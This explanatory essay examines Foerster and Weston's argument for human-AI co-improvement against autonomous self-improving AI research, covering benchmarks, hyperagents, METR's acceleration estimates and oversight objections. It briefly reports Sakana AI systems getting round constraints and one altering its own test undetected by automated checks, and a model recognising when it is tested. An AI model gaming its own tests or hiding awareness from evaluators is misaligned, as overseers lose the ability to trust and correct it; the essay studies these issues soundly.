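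In a separate test on pairs of past experiments, three leading language models read the code and the history and picked the better of the two candidates 65 to 67 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Accuracy rose to 79 percent with five minutes of pilot experiments and to 84 percent with four hours. The models thus have some ability to predict what will work, but a quick trial helps more than further thought. Foster and colleagues also report that two of their runs set new records on AIRS-Bench tasks. One of these runs, on arithmetic word problems, used a model from the same family as one that the AIRA2 audit had flagged for probably having seen the test, so it needs the same scrutiny.

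### Agents that change how they improve

The loop Foerster described in 2025 ran through neuroscience. *Hyperagents*, by Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), with Foerster among the eight authors, tests a tighter loop, in which an AI system works on its own method of improvement. It builds on the Darwin Gödel Machine, an earlier coding agent that repeatedly rewrites its own code and keeps the variants in an archive. People wrote the procedure that determines what the agent changes, and the agent could not alter it. The procedure also suited only programming, where getting better at the task also makes the agent better at editing its own code.

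A hyperagent is a single program with two parts, a task agent that does the job and a meta agent that edits the program, including the meta agent itself. The system picks a parent from an archive of agents, favouring those that score well and have few offspring. The parent writes a modified copy of itself, and the system tests the copy, adds it to the archive and repeats the process. Only the code around the language model changes.

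In programming, the hyperagents rose from 0.084 to 0.267 on the full benchmark, a gain similar to that of the older system, which went from 0.142 to 0.307. They did better on other tasks. At predicting whether a conference had accepted a paper, they went from 0 to 0.710, compared with 0.630 for the automated reviewer of The AI Scientist's second version. The first agent scored 0 only because it failed to answer in the required format. At designing rewards to train a simulated four-legged robot, the hyperagents went from 0.060 to 0.372. When Zhang and colleagues froze the meta agent, the scores on these two tasks were only 0 and 0.213. When they instead adapted the older system to each task by hand, it scored 0.590 and 0.348, not significantly worse than the hyperagents, whose advantage is therefore mostly that they save people this work.

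The more important result is that the hyperagents' improvements transferred to a new task. Zhang and colleagues took hyperagents that had developed on paper review and robotics and had them produce graders for olympiad mathematics. The original meta agent had made almost no progress on this task in 50 rounds, but the transferred hyperagents made substantial progress. Nearly all of the benefit came from the meta agent, which had acquired general methods such as keeping a memory and tracking its performance. The system had therefore learned something about how to improve. But the tasks, tests and language model were all fixed, and Zhang and colleagues state that their results "do not yet establish unbounded or self-accelerating improvement". They call such improvement a long-term motivation, which is hard to reconcile with the paper that Foerster and Weston had published three months before.

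### How far AI speeds up AI research in late 2026

The best evidence on real research now comes from inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), published in November, estimates that the company's agents completed, without help, 46 percent of the research tasks they received that would take a person two to four hours. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that success varied widely with the type of work: the agents succeeded at 79 percent of checks on training runs but failed at 75 percent of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs a finished model. OpenAI says people are still central to AI development. Its staff decide which tasks to hand over, so the success rate depends on their choices as well as on the agents' ability.

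The evaluation group METR examined whether the models themselves are improving faster. Its staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, where they studied internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the central estimate on a combined index of benchmarks was 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95 percent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that other ways of analysing the benchmarks give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4.

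METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration. If that is right, progress without AI's help would be running at about 1.2 times the old pace. Outsiders cannot check much of the reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). In a companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research.

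METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, infers that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. The trend supports some of this alarm, but the extrapolation depends on gains on well-specified tasks carrying over to the rest of research, which METR did not measure. Measurement is also getting harder as models improve, as Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*.

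Research agents fall furthest short of what Foerster expects in choosing problems. People set the tasks, data and measures of success in MLE-bench and AIRS-Bench, and even a hyperagent works towards a score it cannot change. In Foerster's example of a breakthrough that begins in neuroscience, somebody first has to see that a finding about the brain matters for machine learning. A benchmark can hardly test the ability to choose problems, because it may take years to learn whether a question was worth asking.

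## Why Foerster wants people and open publication kept in AI research

Weston and Foerster list the research skills they want people and AI to exercise together, starting with choosing a problem. Their December 2025 paper is an argument about which kind of AI the field should build, and it reports no experiments. Much of the argument depends on how long people will have something to add.

### The argument for co-improvement

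The steps are roughly these:

1. In the long run, AI will surpass people by a wide margin on every measurable task.
2. An AI that improves itself without proper guidance is dangerous, because people may misuse it or because it may pursue the wrong goals.
3. AI cannot yet do AI research on its own, so there is still time to take another route.
4. People and AI are good at different things, so they can do better research together than apart.
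5. AI systems improve most at the skills their developers target, and developers could target research with people.
6. Co-improvement is therefore a faster and safer way to superintelligence than autonomous self-improvement.

Weston and Foerster give the instruction to "solve AI" as an example of a wrong goal, which a system could pursue without regard for human needs. A person taking part in every round has a chance to notice this and change course.

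In the summer of 2026, Zitong Yang, who wrote a doctoral thesis on self-improving AI at Stanford, gave Schlak two reasons for the claim that AI still needs people. People still decide which part of the code an AI should improve, and the AI is still poor at judging whether its own changes work. But this is also the claim most likely to become outdated, and METR's evidence of faster progress at Anthropic suggests that could happen soon.

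Weston and Foerster base their argument about speed on the history of the field. Several of its big shifts paired new data with a new method. One combined ImageNet, a large collection of labelled pictures, with the AlexNet network, and a later one combined text from the web with the transformer design. Each shift took people a lot of work and many dead ends, so Weston and Foerster infer that anything that makes research better will bring the next one sooner. That seems right, but a fully automated researcher would make research better too. The case for collaboration rests on people and AI having different strengths, and Weston and Foerster expect AI to overtake people "in more and more dimensions". Collaboration's speed advantage may therefore be temporary. Its safety advantage could last longer, since a person who slows a system down may still make it safer.

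### What Weston and Foerster would measure and train

Developers worked hard to make language models good at writing code, and they succeeded. Weston and Foerster want the same effort put into research collaboration, first to build benchmarks that measure it, then to develop training data and methods that raise the scores. Their list of skills covers the whole research cycle, from finding a problem and building a test for it to designing and running experiments and analysing the errors. The list also includes developing safety methods, writing the principles a model should follow, and helping groups of people weigh their views and reach a consensus.

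Such benchmarks would be harder to build than those for research agents. Testing whether an assistant is a good collaborator would require comparing a researcher who uses it with a similar researcher working alone, and with the assistant working alone. Every run would take people's time, whereas an agent can attempt a Kaggle competition unattended.

Weston and Foerster prefer better research to more papers, which also affects what counts as success. An assistant that talks a researcher out of a badly designed experiment has improved the research, even if this means one fewer paper.

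Weston and Foerster expect successful co-improvement to end in a superintelligence that can improve itself, which is also the goal of the programme they oppose. Their route differs in that people take part at each step, which gives them more opportunities to guide the system and lets them learn from the work. Yet Weston and Foerster also want people to remain "always a necessary" part of decision-making. It is hard to see how people could be necessary to a system that outperforms them at everything and can improve itself. They most plausibly mean that people would be necessary because societies chose to keep certain decisions for them, even where a machine could decide faster.

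### The case for letting AI improve itself

Some of Foerster's collaborators are pursuing autonomous self-improvement. Jeff Clune, a co-author of The AI Scientist, and Tim Rocktäschel, a professor at University College London who helps lead BOLD, are among the founders of Recursive Superintelligence. The company raised over $650 million at a valuation of $4.65 billion, according to Tech.eu's *Recursive Superintelligence emerges from stealth with $650M raise* (2026).

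*Why I work on self-improving AI despite the risks* gives Clune's three reasons for doing this work. First, superintelligence could cure diseases, create abundance and give everyone a good education, and Clune thinks these benefits outweigh the risks. Second, Clune writes, "I believe it's inevitable that humanity will make self-improving AI", and concludes that people who care about safety should be among those building it. Third, the same methods can make AI safer, for example by automatically searching for a model's failures so that developers can correct them. Clune takes the dangers seriously and signed a 2024 call in *Science* for more work on AI safety.

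Rocktäschel's reason is that knowledge eventually grows too fast for people to absorb. He borrows this idea of an "information barrier" from the novelist Stanisław Lem, according to The Decoder's *AI startup Recursive emerges from stealth with $650 million*. Recursive wants to get past the barrier by fully automating the scientific method, starting with AI research. Its chief executive, Richard Socher, told Amazon (2026) that the company's system could already "outperform years of human optimization", and that this advantage would compound as the research loops ran autonomously.

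Sakana AI, which worked with Foerster on DiscoPOP and The AI Scientist, wants AI systems to go from "static tools to autonomous researchers". It believes recursive self-improvement can work on modest computing budgets, which would let countries and institutions without giant data centres build their own advanced AI. It hopes self-improvement will become "a public good". Foerster also dislikes the concentration of AI in a few companies, so he and Sakana AI disagree mostly about whether people need to be in the loop.

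Sakana AI's systems have found shortcuts around their constraints and made changes to themselves that passed benchmarks but failed in use. The company treats these failures as the central engineering problem of self-improvement. Weston and Foerster would probably see them as a reason to keep people involved, and for now the evidence supports that view. When Sakana AI's latest research system altered its own test, the automatic checks missed the change and a person found it.

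In practice, Recursive is also closer to co-improvement than its stated goal suggests. In October 2026 it released a coding model small enough to run on a laptop. According to Recursive's *Introducing Flint*, "our small team of people and agents" built the model in under four months, and the company's automated research system helped with nearly every part. This shows that such a system can be very useful to a team, but not that the team is unnecessary.

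### Is self-improving AI inevitable?

Clune's claim of inevitability depends on what other developers will do. Conitzer (2026), in *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?*, models the decision as a game between two players, such as companies or countries. Starting recursive self-improvement brings the player who starts it a benefit of 1. Each process that anyone starts does expected damage $r$ to both players. If the risks add up, one player's payoffs are:

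| | The other player starts | The other player holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Start | $1-2r$ | $1-r$ |
| Hold back | $-r$ | $0$ |

Starting changes a player's payoff by $1-r$, whatever the other player does. When $r$ is 3/4, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Both players start and each ends up with −1/2, although each would have had 0 if both had held back. When $r$ is 1/4, both start and both gain. When $r$ is 3/2, starting is a mistake even for a purely selfish player.

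The game changes if self-improvement is either disastrous or harmless regardless of who starts it, because a second process then adds no risk. With $r$ = 3/2 again, if the other player starts, joining in gives −1/2 and holding back gives −3/2. If the other player holds back, starting gives −1/2 and holding back gives 0. So it makes sense to start only if the other player is going to. Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. If one is going to light candles anyway, the other may as well enjoy some too, but both would be much better off if neither did.

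In this model, believing that self-improvement is inevitable helps make it inevitable, and a credible agreement would remove the reason to go ahead. Clune could fairly reply that the model treats $r$ as fixed, whereas the point of joining is to lower it. Neither Clune nor Conitzer has much evidence on whether a careful company makes the outcome safer or just adds another competitor to the race.

### Four objections to co-improvement

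Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, thinks co-improvement is a sensible goal. But in *Import AI 437*, Clark wonders whether its supporters are "just grasping for a world that is unlikely to exist" because automated research makes them anxious. Clark's answer is only "perhaps", and anxious supporters may still be right. Clark's forecast is harder to dismiss. In May 2026 Clark put the chance of AI research and development with no human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60 percent, according to Lermen (2026), in *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks*.

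Weston and Foerster partly answer this objection. They ask the AI community to choose co-improvement while there is time, without predicting that it will win. But they don't explain why a company would keep people in the loop once a rival got faster results without them. If collaboration stops being faster, co-improvement will need agreements or laws to sustain it, and they don't propose any.

The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy already thinks people slow some research down. After Karpathy had spent months tuning a small language model's training by hand, an agent left running overnight found improvements that Karpathy had missed. Fortune (2026) reports that 20 of these changes made a larger model train 11 percent faster. Karpathy concluded that researchers must stop being "the bottleneck", but only in work with objective measures of success. The Decoder's *Andrej Karpathy says humans are now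 the bottleneck in AI research* quotes Karpathy as saying of less measurable work that "anything that feels softer is, like, worse".

Weston and Foerster have no experiment that counters this, and Karpathy is very probably right about tuning a training run. But their argument about speed concerns paradigm shifts, where nobody has a score to optimise in advance. The two positions are compatible if agents run the measurable parts of the research alone and people help decide what is worth measuring. That would be a narrower kind of co-improvement than the paper's, in which people and AI also run experiments together.

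Lermen's objection is more serious because it concerns safety. If 10,000 research agents each produced 1,000 tokens (short pieces of text) per second, together they would produce about 10^12 tokens a day. A thousand full-time researchers, reading 250 words a minute, can read about 10^8 words a day, so the agents would write roughly 10,000 times as much as the people could read. Lermen calculates that this ratio will reach about a million by 2030 if the number of agents grows with the world's computing capacity.

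The figure overstates the problem somewhat, since the head of a large laboratory can set its direction without reading every notebook. But Weston and Foerster promise safety from misalignment as well as steering, and checking that nobody is deceiving you takes much more reading than steering does. Lermen adds that people tend to stop checking a process after its first few good results. People would also have to rely on summaries by other AI systems, which only helps if those systems are trustworthy, and alignment research has yet to work out how to make AI trustworthy.

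Conitzer has a similar worry about people who formally approve each step. Judges may already hesitate to overrule a simple program that labels a defendant high-risk, and overruling a superhuman AI's endorsement of its successor would be much harder. Even so, Conitzer considers human involvement essential to good judgement and calls fully automated alignment research almost a contradiction in terms.

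Weston and Foerster offer a partial reply. They expect AI to help people find the flaws in AI, and they think more capable models can be safer. Jailbreaks, for example, work because a model doesn't understand that someone is tricking it. But a model that understands more may also recognize when it is being tested. Lermen cites an analysis of the internal activity of Anthropic's Mythos model that found signs of such recognition in 29 percent of test transcripts, though the model mentioned it in only about 1 percent. Lermen also warns of methods that let models reason in a form people cannot read, and Weston co-wrote one of the papers cited for this.

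It is still unclear how fast research can go with people in the loop. People can keep control if the agents wait for them to understand each round, but the research then slows to their pace. If the agents don't wait, people may have little real influence. Weston and Foerster say that co-improvement is both faster and safer, but at large scale it may be possible to have only one of the two.

Julian Togelius, a professor at New York University, is concerned about how automation affects scientists. NYU's *What the Rise of AI Scientists May Mean for Human Research* reports that he thinks systems that generate hypotheses and read the literature raise questions about the future role of human researchers. For many scientists, these tasks are much of what makes the work meaningful, and faster discoveries would not make up for losing them. Weston and Foerster answer this concern better than the others,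 since they want people to become more capable through research and to take part in all of it. But they also expect AI to take on more of the workload and would share tasks with it, including brainstorming. A scientist whose ideas are always worse than the machine's may still be involved in the research but not find it very meaningful.

### Does the argument fit Foerster's own work?

Foerster helped to build The AI Scientist and Hyperagents, which both work without people. On a charitable reading, this is consistent with his wish to keep people in research. Collaboration needs a capable partner, and an agent that can run experiments alone can also run them for a person. Research on autonomous agents also reveals how they fail, as the audit of AIRA2's records did. Finally, Weston and Foerster do not reject self-improvement as an eventual result, but object to removing people on the way there.

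The premises that Foerster and his co-authors start from also support a criticism of their work. If AI systems improve most at the skills developers target, then the skills Foerster's projects target matter. AIRS-Bench, AIRA2 and Hyperagents, all from early 2026, score agents that work alone. A team that wanted AI to become a better research partner would eventually have to measure how well it works with a person.

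Foerster's earlier remarks also sound less cautious than the paper. In January 2025 Foerster told Cashin-Garbutt that "most revolutions in the world come from closing the loop". That loop included human neuroscience, though, so the remark doesn't endorse research without people. Foerster may have changed emphasis during 2025, or may see autonomous agents and collaboration as parts of one programme. The second reading would explain how someone could do both kinds of work in good faith, but collaboration, the more distinctive half of the programme, is still mostly unbuilt.

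### Openness as a safety measure

Foerster has said that open release is the only long-term hope for AI safety. Foerster conceded to Cashin-Garbutt that somebody could use the laboratory's learning algorithms for "nefarious purposes". But Foerster argues that publishing everything would let security researchers see the same code and protect systems against it, and that many scientists together would find more problems than one company could.

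Foerster is also "not a big fan of the accumulation of power in closed-source AI companies", and gave this as a reason for returning to FAIR, one of the few places that combined open research with large resources. The aim there was to overtake the closed companies with new approaches. Someone who thinks the main danger is a few companies controlling AI will accept more risk of misuse from open publication than someone who mainly fears individual criminals.

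By December the position was more guarded. Weston and Foerster still argue that science advances when others can verify and build on results, and they regret that industrial laboratories are publishing less. They quote a 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which Clark co-wrote, to argue that companies should not use the risk of misuse as an excuse for secrecy when their real concern is competition. But they now accept "managed openness" where it is needed to prevent harm. They don't say who would manage it or what people should withhold, so the phrase gives little guidance on any particular release.

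One objection to open publication is that released tools also help attackers, and nobody can take back a model that thousands of people have downloaded. Lermen cites a 2026 study in which researchers trained open models on chemistry answers from a closed, safeguarded model. The open models then became better at dangerous chemistry that the answers had not covered. Closed companies are part of this problem, since one of their models supplied the answers, but the open models made this use of the answers possible.

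Foerster's argument about defence works best for software, where someone who sees a flaw can fix it. It works less well for chemistry or biology, where knowing about a weapon may not protect anyone against it. However, Lambert (2026), in *Where I stand on RSI*, recalls that the main risks people raised in the 2023 and 2024 debates over open-source AI did not appear when predicted. This is a good reason to distrust confident predictions about timing, but it is weak evidence about the risks of today's far more capable models.

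Openness also creates a problem for co-improvement, because anyone who downloads an open research agent can remove the step at which it consults a person. Open release spreads power, as Foerster wants, but it also adds players to Conitzer's game, and it is harder for hundreds of laboratories to agree to hold back than for two.

### BOLD

BOLD gives Foerster a chance to put both ideas into practice. UKRI had planned to support one laboratory with £40 million, but decided instead to share up to £60 million between BOLD and a laboratory led by University College London, which will develop open-source AI for widely available hardware. BOLD's share is small compared with Recursive's funding, and Foerster accepts that Britain cannot win by outspending the largest companies.

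Two of BOLD's three lines of research are on training networks without backpropagation, to save computing power and energy, and on robots that learn with limited data and onboard computing. The third, "human-centric learning and discovery", is the closest to co-improvement. According to the University of Oxford, it will involve training AI to work with people, including as "co-scientists" that help research teams generate ideas and test hypotheses. BOLD also plans to publish benchmarks. If some of these test people and AI working together, they would provide the measurements that Weston and Foerster called for.

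BOLD's commitment to openness is more concrete than the co-improvement paper's. BOLD promises to release its training software, model weights, benchmarks and evaluation data. It will also study decentralised development, in which universities, organisations and individuals help shape models that suit their own needs. In the first phase it plans to recruit 12 fellows and 18 doctoral students.

Open software does not remove the dependence on a few large companies, however. The University of Oxford reports that NVIDIA has given the teams behind BOLD grants, computing resources and engineering support, and that AMD plans to provide computing resources. Both chipmakers also invested in Recursive, which aims to automate the scientific method completely. Rocktäschel co-founded Recursive and belongs to the leadership team of BOLD, which wants to keep humans in the loop.
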